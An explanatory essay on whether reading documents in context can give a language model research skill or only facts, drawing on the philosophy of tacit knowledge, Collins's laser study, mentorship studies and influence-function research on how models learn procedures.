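# Can reading documents give an AI research skill, or only facts?

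## The question and the argument behind it

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. Developers can train the model on a document, which changes the model itself, or a user can give the document to a finished model while it works, which changes only what the model produces on that occasion. The model can get facts from a document either way, but it is much less obvious that it can get a skill from one it reads while working. A model that reads a field's papers only while working might gain some of a researcher's judgement and working habits, or it might gain little more than findings to quote.

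The answer matters most for fields with little text to train on. One is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and engineers already build AI systems to do parts of it. If reading documents can make up for this shortage, a research team can get a useful assistant by giving the right documents to a general-purpose model; otherwise, someone has to change how the model is trained.

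### Weights and context

Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights store whatever the model keeps from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, describes how training sets the weights. The model makes a prediction, and where the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve later predictions.

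Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model goes through an enormous collection of documents, predicting each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained its larger model, which has 1.6 trillion adjustable numbers, or weights, on 33 trillion tokens. Post-training follows, and it changes the weights too. Developers first train the model to imitate worked examples, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and they reward the better attempts. For DeepSeek-V4, the company put separate copies of the model through both steps to produce specialists in mathematics, coding and other areas, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists did.

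Post-training usually involves far less text than pretraining, and it does not erase what a model learned in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several mid-sized models from scratch. For one of them, about one per cent of the pretraining text was invented documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. In multiple-choice dilemmas, that model picked the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. After both models had identical post-training and were instructed to behave well, the rates were 9% with the documents and 34% without. The experiment measured how a model tends to act, so it does not directly test research skill, but it shows that a small share of pretraining text can have a lasting effect on the weights.

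After a developer releases a model, its weights don't change until the next round of training. The model's context consists of the user's request, the developer's instructions, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. The model computes each new token from both the context and the weights, so a change in either can change the answer. Reading a paper adds it to the context but doesn't change the weights, and the next conversation starts without the paper.

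Documents can be added to a model's context through retrieval, in which a search program picks out passages that match the request and inserts them, or through long context, in which whole documents are loaded. Retrieval spread because early models had room for so little text. Google's *Long context* gives the old limit as 8,000 tokens and the capacity of its Gemini models as a million, or about eight English novels of average length. DeepSeek-V4 also takes a million. The difference matters for research because loading a whole paper brings in results that nobody thought to search for, such as an awkward one in the appendix, which retrieval can miss.

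Developers already use both routes to keep models current. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes repeated fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) alongside access to external databases of recent facts. Nobody doubts that context can supply facts. It can also improve performance, since a model that sees a few solved examples in its context will often do better on the next one, an effect researchers call in-context learning. The question is how far that effect extends and whether it ever amounts to a new skill.

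### How small the alignment literature is

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the field by its aim of making AI behave in line with human intentions and values. Some people pursue that aim by running experiments on models, others by writing mathematics, and others by arguing about what words like "goal" or "deception" should mean when applied to a machine.

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, June 2022) is the most detailed inventory. It covers roughly 6,000 items, including 707 research preprints, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a curated discussion site where much of the field's theory appears), 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal sites, 23 books, and many reports, transcripts, newsletter summaries and wiki entries. Combined output on the forum and the preprint server had risen from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400.

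Their whole dataset held 89.2 million tokens. Only part of that was alignment writing, because they also collected comparison texts: some 28,000 posts from the general forum LessWrong, a thousand papers from a search on quantum physics, and other AI research. Even the full dataset would equal fewer than three of every million tokens in the 33 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V4. The comparison is crude, because the field has grown a good deal since 2022 and a developer can repeat scarce documents during training. Alignment research is scarce even though text about AI in general is plentiful. When Tice and colleagues filtered their pretraining data for discussion of AI and for menacing fictional machines, the filter caught 9.3% of it.

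Newer counts are larger, partly because the field has grown and partly because they use looser definitions. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), puts AI safety research at about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, under a definition it describes as very broad. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a language model to sort every paper accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, by title and abstract. It finds 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 since 2019. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, with NeurIPS still to come).

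The alignment literature is therefore small only in relative terms, and that description fits less well every year. The literature is also spread very unevenly across the field. The conference count includes 657 papers on interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models, and 27 on agent foundations, the abstract theory of systems that pursue goals. But that count leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the theory appears. In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues found that conceptual groundwork formed the largest of their five clusters, with 988 articles, and tended to appear on the Alignment Forum. A model's exposure to alignment theory may therefore depend heavily on whether its developer included a handful of websites in its training data.

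*The case for removing alignment and ML research* proposes leaving such research out of training data as a safety measure. But one of the researchers behind *Alignment Pretraining* warns that filtering out writing about misalignment could harm efforts to automate alignment research. Whatever a developer includes, the newest papers will always come out after the training run, so a model can read them only in its context.

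### Four premises and a conclusion

The pessimistic view of document access, the insufficiency argument, runs as follows.

P1. Competent research needs skills beyond the knowledge of facts.

P2. A model forms those skills by training on many instances of them.

P3. A document in context can inform a model but cannot form such a skill in it.

P4. The skills that alignment research needs do not carry over from training on other fields.

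Conclusion: a model trained on little alignment writing stays weak at alignment research, however much of it the model may read.

P1 relies on an old distinction between declarative knowledge, which is knowing that something is so, and procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to do something. A student can recite what a control group is for and still not notice that an experiment lacks one. The skills in question include everyday procedural reasoning, such as knowing which step to take next and how to check it. They also include research taste (judging well which questions and results deserve effort before anyone knows how they will turn out), problem framing (turning a vague worry into a question that someone can work on) and conceptual fluency (using a concept correctly in cases its definition does not explicitly cover).

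The "instances" in P2 can be texts that show a skill in use or tasks that reward good performance, so the premise covers post-training as well as pretraining. The word "many" matters because if a few dozen instances were enough, 6,000 documents might be plenty.

P3 is a stronger claim than that context never changes a model's weights. A model's performance depends on both its weights and its context, so new text could in principle give it an ability that it lacked with the same weights alone. If P3 is true, this does not happen for research skills, and experiments can test whether it does.

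P4 needs its own defence, because alignment research borrows from machine learning, mathematics, philosophy and economics, and general training data contain plenty of all four. One possible defence is that the field is immature. Kirchner and colleagues note that some researchers call it pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has not yet converged on a dominant approach. A sense of good work learned from settled sciences might therefore be a poor guide to good alignment research.

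### Fifty papers and a request

Suppose a team takes a model with little alignment writing in its training, loads fifty alignment papers on lie detectors for language models into its context, and asks it to choose the next study and frame the question. These lie detectors are small programs designed to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether its output is deceptive. The papers would fit, because a million-token context has room for about 12,000 words per paper at the ratio of words to tokens in the 2022 dataset.

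The papers give the model the accuracy figures for each detector, enough detail to repeat many of the methods, the competing definitions of deception, and suggestions for further work.

Other things may be missing from the papers. The best accuracy figure may come from lies that the researchers scripted themselves, which would make an experienced reader distrust it, though none of the papers includes that warning. Researchers may have suggested a follow-up study because it is easy to do. Two definitions of deception may give the same result for every published case but differ on the one that matters, a model that misleads without representing anything as false. The papers will also mostly leave out studies that the researchers tried and abandoned. A model that lacked the relevant skills would probably propose something respectable but dull, such as running the best detector again on a larger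 model.

The scene is close to current practice. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents first compile a survey of earlier methods, and five automated researchers then read it and propose fixes for a known failure. But the failure and the benchmarks for scoring progress are set before the automated researchers start, so the system doesn't do the hardest part of the request above, deciding what to study.

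### Where the argument can break

The conclusion depends on ruling out all three ways a model could get the skills for this request. It could learn them by training on alignment research itself, but given P2 there is too little of that. It could transfer them from other subjects, which P4 rules out, or learn them from the fifty papers, which P3 rules out.

If P4 is false, the model already has the skills and lacks only the facts. Medicine and psychology have many tests that worked on the cases used to develop them but failed on new ones. A model that had learned from those fields to check where the test cases came from could do the same for the lie detectors, and the fifty papers would supply the details it needed. The conclusion then fails even if P3 is true and no document ever formed a skill.

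If P3 is false, the conclusion fails even though the model retains nothing for later conversations. Several of the fifty papers may criticise earlier ones. By following how those criticisms are argued, the model might become able to criticise a result that none of the papers discusses, as long as they stay in its context. It would have to read the papers again next time, but it would answer the current request well.

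Each premise may hold for some skills and fail for others. Habits of checking might transfer from other sciences while research taste does not, or a document might convey a procedure well but a sense of what matters poorly. The conclusion stands if alignment research requires even one skill that the model can get neither from other fields nor from its reading. A critic therefore has to show that each required skill is available from at least one of those sources.

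Where an AI's research skills come from also affects what a research team should do. If the skills carry over from other fields, an ordinary reading list of results and definitions is enough. If they do not, but the AI can learn them from documents, the team has to choose the kinds of documents it loads much more carefully. It may also need to write some that do not yet exist, such as a record of why an experienced researcher rejected nine ideas before choosing a tenth.

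## What tacit skill is, and whether text can carry it

*The Concept of Mind* (1949), by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is the best-known modern defence of the idea that competence takes more than facts. Ryle called declarative knowledge "knowing that" and procedural knowledge "knowing how". He rejected the view that knowing how is only more knowing that, which he called the "intellectualist legend". He pointed out that a stupid player of a game does not become a clever one by hearing truths about it.

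### Ryle's regress

Ryle's main argument assumes the legend and draws an absurd result from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the argument in several ways, and the simplest runs roughly like this:

1. To do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a true statement about how to do it.
2. Considering a statement is itself something that a person can do intelligently or stupidly, for instance by picking a statement that doesn't fit the case.
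3. So the person must first consider a second statement, about which statement to pick and how to apply it.
4. Considering the second statement intelligently takes a third, and so on without end.

Nobody could ever get as far as acting. Since people do act intelligently, Ryle concluded that the legend is false.

Ryle also borrowed a version from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts that as well and still doesn't see it. The teacher could keep adding statements forever without helping, because the student lacks the ability to draw an inference, which he distinguished from "a bit of extra information".

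A model with a folder of papers in its context could be in the student's position. Suppose someone adds a guide to the fifty papers on lie detectors, with the rule "when an accuracy figure looks too good, look up how the researchers made the test cases". To apply this rule, the model has to recognise a figure that is too good. A second page could define that as anything above 95%, but then the model has to recognise the easy tasks on which 95% is unremarkable. It also has to know how to use what it finds. The relevant passage may report only that the researchers instructed a model to answer falsely, and the reader has to recognise that as a scripted lie. Some retrieval systems search automatically, so the model doesn't have to decide when to look, but it still has to know what to do with the result.

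### The intellectualist reply

Carl Ginet answered Ryle in 1975 by denying the first step of his argument, that people must consider what they know before they can use it. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door, acting on the knowledge that this will open it, without putting that knowledge into words, even silently.

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, built on this reply and argued that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that. They held that only intentional actions draw on knowledge-how, so a clown who tumbles on purpose uses it but a person who trips does not. Bringing a fact to mind is often unintentional, as when a driver sees a red light and brakes, so it needs no know-how of its own and the regress does not start.

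Intellectualists still have to explain why hearing the right statement so often fails to produce the skill. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner believes this but still can't swim. Intellectualists reply that the beginner knows the right proposition in the wrong way, by observation, whereas a swimmer knows it under a "practical mode of presentation". Many critics find that notion obscure or suspect that it is knowledge-how under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program. In her account, representing a task practically means breaking it into instructions so basic that the person or system can already carry out each one.

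Intellectualists think skill is a kind of knowledge of truths, but they agree that a person can be told the truth a skilled person knows and still not gain the skill, as the swimming case shows. So even if intellectualists are right about skill, a document that states the relevant truth may not give its reader the skill.

Philosophers still dispute how much of the regress survives. Weatherson reports in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* that most philosophers think Ginet refuted it, but revives the argument in a form that doesn't depend on intention. Applying the right maxim to a situation, or remembering to check a blind spot, can be intelligent even when it isn't intentional. If all intelligent performance manifests know-how, the regress starts again. One intellectualist reply is that such a performance is evidence of know-how, as rings are evidence of a tree's age, but isn't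 guided by it. *Problems with Intellectualism* answers a related reply by arguing that automatic mechanisms cannot both stop the regress and adequately explain skilled action.

Answering the question about documents doesn't require settling this debate. Both sides accept that a knower must have some way to apply knowledge without consulting more knowledge. In a language model, that ability has to come from the weights, so the model always needs some ability before it can use documents. But the weights don't necessarily have to hold the particular skill in question already. A general ability to follow written instructions might be enough, if the instructions break the skill into steps the model can already take. Any model that can read a methods section can follow the instruction "Check who wrote the test cases", but "Judge whether the result matters" would have to be broken down further,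 if anyone can do that. The regress therefore supports P1, the premise that research takes more than facts, but gives little support to P3.

### What Polanyi and Collins mean by "tacit"

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He could ride a bicycle, but that did not mean he could explain how he kept his balance. Similarly, most people can pick out a familiar face from a crowd but cannot explain how they do it.

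In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins, who has spent much of his career watching physicists work, divides what Polanyi called tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or because it never occurred to them that anyone needed telling. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and individuals pick it up by taking part in the group's life. Cycling in traffic also takes collective knowledge, because a cyclist has to know what drivers in that town expect.

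Research done at a keyboard depends little on somatic knowledge but a good deal on the other two kinds. Collins's best-known case shows how hard those two can be to tell apart in practice.

### Building a laser from the literature

A TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, at which an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the first one in early 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

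Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded did so by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve links Collins traced involved someone moving for a longer stay. Two respondents described trying to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and neither attempt worked. Published papers mostly let people know what others had achieved. Even the news that the laser existed reached most British scientists through a short item in *New Scientist*.

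One of the missing details was the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its resistance to rapid changes in current) was too high and the laser would not fire. Visitors to a working laboratory saw the capacitor mounted in a metal frame close to the electrode and copied the arrangement. Collins and Thorne (2026) point out in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that the visitors could do this without understanding inductance. The inductance explanation became widely known only later.

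Contact did not always help, because the experts did not fully understand their own machines. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. A source laboratory passed on equations for shaping the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which defeated one British group. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

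The study is weaker evidence against text than it first appears, because some of the authors were withholding information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists competing for grants would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but not volunteer anything the visitor hadn't thought to ask. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to build from it when Collins wrote. This would have been a much fairer test of what text can do, but the laboratory first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and changed its choice of electrode material as a result.

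Missing tacit knowledge can hold up a field for much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how slowly a vibrating piece of sapphire loses energy. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat them, succeeding in 1999. Collins blames the failure to pass on tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay.

### What apprenticeship seems to add

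If much of a researcher's skill passes from person to person, the choice of supervisor should affect a researcher's career. This effect is hard to measure because strong students seek out strong supervisors. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to address this problem using records of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They grouped mentors who were similar on eleven measures, including citations, productivity and number of students, but one mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Students who graduated before the prize could not have chosen their mentor because of it.

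In the raw data, students of the future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. Once the researchers adjusted for differences such as the students' own citations and whether they had prizewinning co-authors, the estimated odds were 2.1 and 1.4 times as high. The two groups of students had gone to similarly ranked universities for their first jobs. For about ten years, the students of the future prizewinners had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year against 37, but then they overtook the others.

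The matching cannot rule out that perceptive students spotted something in a future prizewinner that the eleven measures miss, or that a prizewinner's students benefit from better connections. Ma and colleagues did not measure tacit knowledge, but they offer it as a possible explanation and suggest that it might include ways of choosing problems and framing questions. Students did best when they worked on topics different from their mentor's and wrote few of their papers with the mentor. This is the most useful result for the question about documents, because if these students learned something from their mentors, it was probably not a set of findings about one topic. A skill that carries over to a new topic counts a little against P4, the premise that alignment skills do not transfer from other fields, though moving to a new topic is usually a smaller change than moving from medicine to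 alignment.

Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers, mainly in biomedical science, who had trained both as graduate students and as postdoctoral researchers. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more to their later success than the graduate mentor did. By the postdoctoral stage a trainee has had years to read the literature, so the result fits the idea that working with someone adds something that reading does not. But neither study separates a mentor's conversation from a mentor's written comments on drafts, so some of what apprentices absorb may already be in text that nobody publishes.

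### Three claims in one word

People who call research skill tacit may mean that nobody has written it down, that nobody could write it down, or that reading it once would not be enough. The laser stories include examples of all three, and a team deciding what to give a model needs to know which kind it is dealing with.

If a skill is missing from the documents because nobody has written it down, writing more can fix that. The length of the capacitor lead was tacit knowledge in 1970 and takes one sentence to state today. Collins and Thorne count emails and messages between colleagues who know each other as a continuation of their conversation. Some of this knowledge therefore already exists as text that a team could load into a model's context now, and interviews and laboratory notes could supply more. But someone still has to discover which details matter, and the banister rail shows that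 experts can be wrong about that. Collins and Thorne add that an active science keeps producing new tacit knowledge, so its written record will always lag behind.

The claim that nobody could write the skill down may mean only that nobody can state it as a set of rules. Collins gives the example of the symbol *x* in algebra. A full list of rules for using *x* would grow into a list of every use anyone has made of it, and would still not settle how to use it next. Yet every page of algebra people write shows the skill in use, and language models have learned to use *x* from such pages. A model might therefore learn a skill that can be shown in text but not stated as rules, either by training on many examples or perhaps from a few good ones in its context.

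In the stronger sense, a tacit skill leaves no usable trace in text. A model then can't learn it from documents, either by reading them in context or by pretraining on them. The insufficiency argument depends on training succeeding where reading fails, so a skill of this kind doesn't support it when the training consists of text. Reinforcement learning might still produce the skill if the developers can recognise good work without being able to explain what makes it good.

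That leaves skills that someone has written down but that a reader does not acquire by reading. A beginner can read an accurate book about swimming and still be unable to swim. P3 requires that such skills exist for a model too, and the human examples do not settle that. People forget what they read, and they need practice partly so that they can act quickly without going back to the book. A model can keep the text in its context and consult it at every step. But it may still lack the ability to see that the text applies to the case at hand, which is where Ryle's regress began. If that ability comes from practice, a model might gain it through further training, or through attempts and corrections that stay in its context. Only experiments can show whether the second route works.

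### Do language models have tacit knowledge?

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, using philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 definition. Under this definition, a system that tacitly knows a rule must have an internal mechanism that handles all the cases the rule covers, even though the rule is not spelled out anywhere in the system. A system that had memorised each case separately would give the same answers but would not tacitly know the rule.

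Davies thought that neural networks could not meet this standard, because a network represents the same word slightly differently in each context. Budding replies that current models place similar meanings close together, which is enough to send them through the same mechanism. Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a small part of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit also changed the model's answers to paraphrased questions about the tower's location, and mostly left its answers on unrelated matters the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to spread or spread too far. Other researchers also found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether Meng's team had found where the fact was stored.

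Anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is, so its location is not tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Davies's definition concerns how a system holds its knowledge, so a fact can qualify as easily as a skill. The definition also suggests a useful test for documents. If a model has picked up a rule from a page in its context, changing the rule on the page should change the model's behaviour in every case the rule covers, including cases that look nothing like the examples given.

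Collins and Thorne are far more sceptical. Their argument begins with a physics professor's critique of the standard method for detecting gravitational waves, which Collins had sent to several specialists in the field. One praised it as professionally done, but they all declined to follow it up. They had not heard of the author or the journal, the citations came from a small, closed circle, and the paper resembled other attacks on relativity that the field had long since stopped discussing. Collins and Thorne hold that scientists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking within small groups of experts, and that language models have no access to those conversations.

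Some of this knowledge stopped being tacit when Collins published the list of reasons. A model with the list in its context could check an author's record and look for circular citations. The list would help less in deciding when to make an exception, as physicists did for Joseph Weber, who had earned their respect, when they took time over his surprising claims. If expert talk is indispensable, training on every paper in the field would not supply it either.

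Collins and Thorne also tested models on a variant of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a contestant who wants a car should switch boxes after the host reveals a goat. In their version, the players have survived an apocalypse. All twenty models advised switching. The researchers kept the answers of ten out of fourteen people, and all ten considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail on questions nobody has written about yet, and that later improvements come from new human writing or from developers' corrections.

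That is a lot to conclude from one puzzle, a handful of people, and models from April 2025. The paper also contains a result that points the other way. An early version of ChatGPT missed the point when a questioner made the doors glass, so the contestant could see the car. After later versions learned to handle the glass doors, Collins invented a variant in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they do not know how.

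Collins and Thorne allow that a model could one day sit in on experts' conversations and learn from them. Collins did this himself for 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and came to understand the field well. He still could not make all the judgements the physicists could, which he and Thorne attribute to his never having served a general apprenticeship in physics. A transcript of those conversations would fit into a model's context as easily as a paper does, but in their view a reader without that wider training would miss much of what the physicists meant.

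## Where a model's reasoning procedures come from

P2 is the premise that a model forms research skills by training on many instances of them. A research skill would be hard to trace to particular training documents, but Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced school mathematics skills this way in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked whether a model that correctly works out (7 − 4) × 7 is repeating 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21 from its training documents, or using a method it learned from documents that do similar sums with other numbers.

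### Influence functions

The obvious way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results, but nobody could afford to do that for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model instead:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

- x is the document, and θ is the full list of the model's weights.
- L(x, θ) is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the document. Its gradient, ∇L(x, θ), lists how fast the loss would rise with an increase in each weight. Training moves the weights the other way, hence the minus sign.
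- H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- f(θ) is the log-probability that the model gives to a particular answer, and ∇f(θ) lists how it responds to each weight. The raised T only turns this list on its side, so that the multiplication gives a single number.

The right-hand part, −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ), estimates how the weights would shift if the document had counted slightly more in training. The shift is large in directions where the total loss is nearly flat, and small where movement would worsen the model's other predictions. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) gives the effect of that shift on the answer. A score of 1 means the document raised the answer's log-probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely. A negative score means the document made the answer less likely.

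For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 7 billion rows and columns, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. They tested on a smaller problem whether it finds documents that matter. They fine-tuned a model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, removed the 2,000 with the highest estimated influence, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. Its accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random.

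### Tracing a slope calculation

The two main models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, came from Cohere's Command R series and were trained on the same data. Ruis and colleagues drew 5 million documents from that data, about 2.5 billion tokens. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. Half of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of the line through two points. The other half were two-step arithmetic for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. For every question, they ranked all 5 million documents by their influence on the model's answer, including its written working.

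When asked for the slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19), the larger model wrote down the rule, change in *y* divided by change in *x*, and got (19 − 62) / (95 − 94) = −43. For a second question, with the points (90, 20) and (94, 64), it followed the same steps and got (64 − 20) / (94 − 90) = 11. The documents' scores for the two questions correlated at 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the model were repeating stored results, the two answers should instead depend on different documents, because a page containing 19 − 62 doesn't help with 64 − 20.

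Some of that agreement comes from layout, since the two answers were identical apart from the numbers. Two of the smaller model's slope answers had the same result but correlated at only 0.55, apparently because one had fewer line breaks. To test how much surface similarity could explain, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but contained the answer, such as one that states a line's slope and then asks for it. In the smaller model, slope questions correlated with each other at 0.32 on average, but with that control question at only 0.05.

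The evidence is weaker for linear equations. The 20 equations form 190 pairs, and only 34 of those pairs correlated more strongly than any pairing of an equation with another kind of question. For the same model's slope questions, the figure was 138 out of 190. Ruis and colleagues accept that superficial features explain most of the correlation among the equations.

The researchers also checked whether the 500 most influential documents for each question contained its answer. With the smaller model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. They counted a reasoning answer as found even if its steps were scattered across several documents. Some intermediate steps were in the sample but outside the top 500. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found lower-ranked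 documents containing such a step, for example 5 + 4 = 9.

The documents that ranked highly often gave a method. An explanation of how to calculate a slope, as a formula or code, appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. One was a short JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) for whatever points the user supplies.

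Programming material was common among the documents that most influenced answers to reasoning questions. Documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared in the top 50 about 50 times as often as chance would predict with the smaller model, and 62 times with the larger. Other code was about twice as common as expected over much of the rankings. But code was also over-represented among the documents that made correct answers less likely, and among the influential documents for the control questions, so the finding does not show that code teaches reasoning.

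A typical document also had less influence on a reasoning answer than on a factual one, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. This fits the idea that a model learns a procedure from many documents that each contribute a little. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, which fits the idea less well. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a model has to see a fact repeatedly to memorise it, but they also say the difference could be noise.

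### What the study leaves open

The sample was only a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that it missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for sums this simple. They also traced influence only to pretraining data, although fine-tuned versions of the models had produced the answers. Their analysis covered only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. It treated the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as fixed. This omission matters for a comparison with reading, because a model uses its context through attention.

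Influence scores are also easy to misread. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced the factual answers of a model with 8 billion weights. Keyword search was better than their influence method at finding passages that stated a given fact. But when they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, those chosen by influence raised the probability of the right answer more. Some influential passages only mentioned similar names or the same kind of relationship. So even if an answer doesn't appear in the top 500 documents, the model may still have stored it. The gap between factual and reasoning questions is harder to dismiss, because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both.

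The researchers showed that these models probably learned to calculate slopes from training documents that demonstrate the method. But they never tested whether a model without the method could follow it from a page in its context, which is the larger problem for the insufficiency argument. Such a model might have been able to, just as someone who learned chess by watching games might have learned it from a rulebook instead.

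In one set of control questions, a prompt states that the tallest mountain on the planet Zog is Wirtu, at 29,029 feet, and then asks for the tallest mountain and its height. The model answers correctly from the prompt, so its context has supplied a fact. The missing test would explain an unfamiliar calculation and then ask the model to do it with new numbers, to see whether context can also supply a skill. Retrieving written procedures for a model to follow comes closer to that test, but Ruis and colleagues did not try it. Their results support P2 but neither support nor weaken P3, the premise about documents in context.

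These findings bear slightly more on P4, the premise that alignment skills do not transfer from other fields. Documents that helped with slopes tended not to help with arithmetic or equations, so the procedures in this study seem specific to one task. But similar influence scores are only indirect evidence of transfer, which experimenters can test better by changing the training data.

### Training on procedures deliberately

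Ruis and colleagues concluded that developers may not need pretraining data that covers every case and could focus on text that demonstrates procedures. Later researchers added such text to training data and measured the effect.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which small models were first trained on sequences generated by simple algorithms, then fine-tuned on a series of test tasks. Which abilities improved depended on the kind of sequence. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models that began with similar abstract data also did better on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, two tests of commonsense reasoning. This evidence of transfer between very different materials counts somewhat against P4, although neither test resembles research.

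In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues separated learning facts from learning to combine them. In one experiment, they invented 32 people linked by 32 kinds of relationship. The training text stated every relationship on its own, and some of the text also worked through chains, following several relationships in turn to reach a final person. The researchers left some relationships out of these chains, then tested the model on chains that needed at least one of them.

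In every reported setting, training on a mixture of single facts and worked chains beat training on either one alone. The model learned a way of combining facts and could apply it to facts it had never seen combined. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to apply an existing skill to new facts, though here the new facts came from training and not from the context.

For a simplified model, Huang and colleagues also derived how much weight training should give to single facts:

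β(z) = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1))

Here z is the number of steps in a chain multiplied by the share of facts that appear in chains. With two-step chains that cover half the facts, z is 1 and the best weight is one half. With four-step chains that cover three-quarters of the facts, z is 3 and the best weight rises to about 0.61. Longer chains therefore call for more plain facts. The proposed explanation is that long chains use up more of the training budget and leave less for covering the facts.

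A later experiment trained models with 150 million weights on 10 billion tokens of real mathematical text. Replacing a fifth of a general mathematics collection with worked solutions cut the prediction error on school word problems from 1.785 to 1.608. Training on worked solutions alone raised it to 7.513. There were only 277 million tokens of solutions, so the model trained on them alone saw each one about 36 times, compared with about seven times at the best mixture. A developer with a small alignment literature might therefore gain from repeating it within a larger collection, but training on little else could make the model much worse.

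The timing of the worked solutions also mattered, though a moderate delay had little effect. When Huang and colleagues withheld them for the first 40% of training but still used the same total amount, the error rose only from 1.744 to 1.771. Withholding them until the last fifth raised it to 2.411, but the model then trained on nothing except worked solutions, so the delay may not be the only cause. Huang and colleagues also cite Akter and colleagues (2026), who found that moving reasoning examples from pretraining to later fine-tuning loses some of the benefit.

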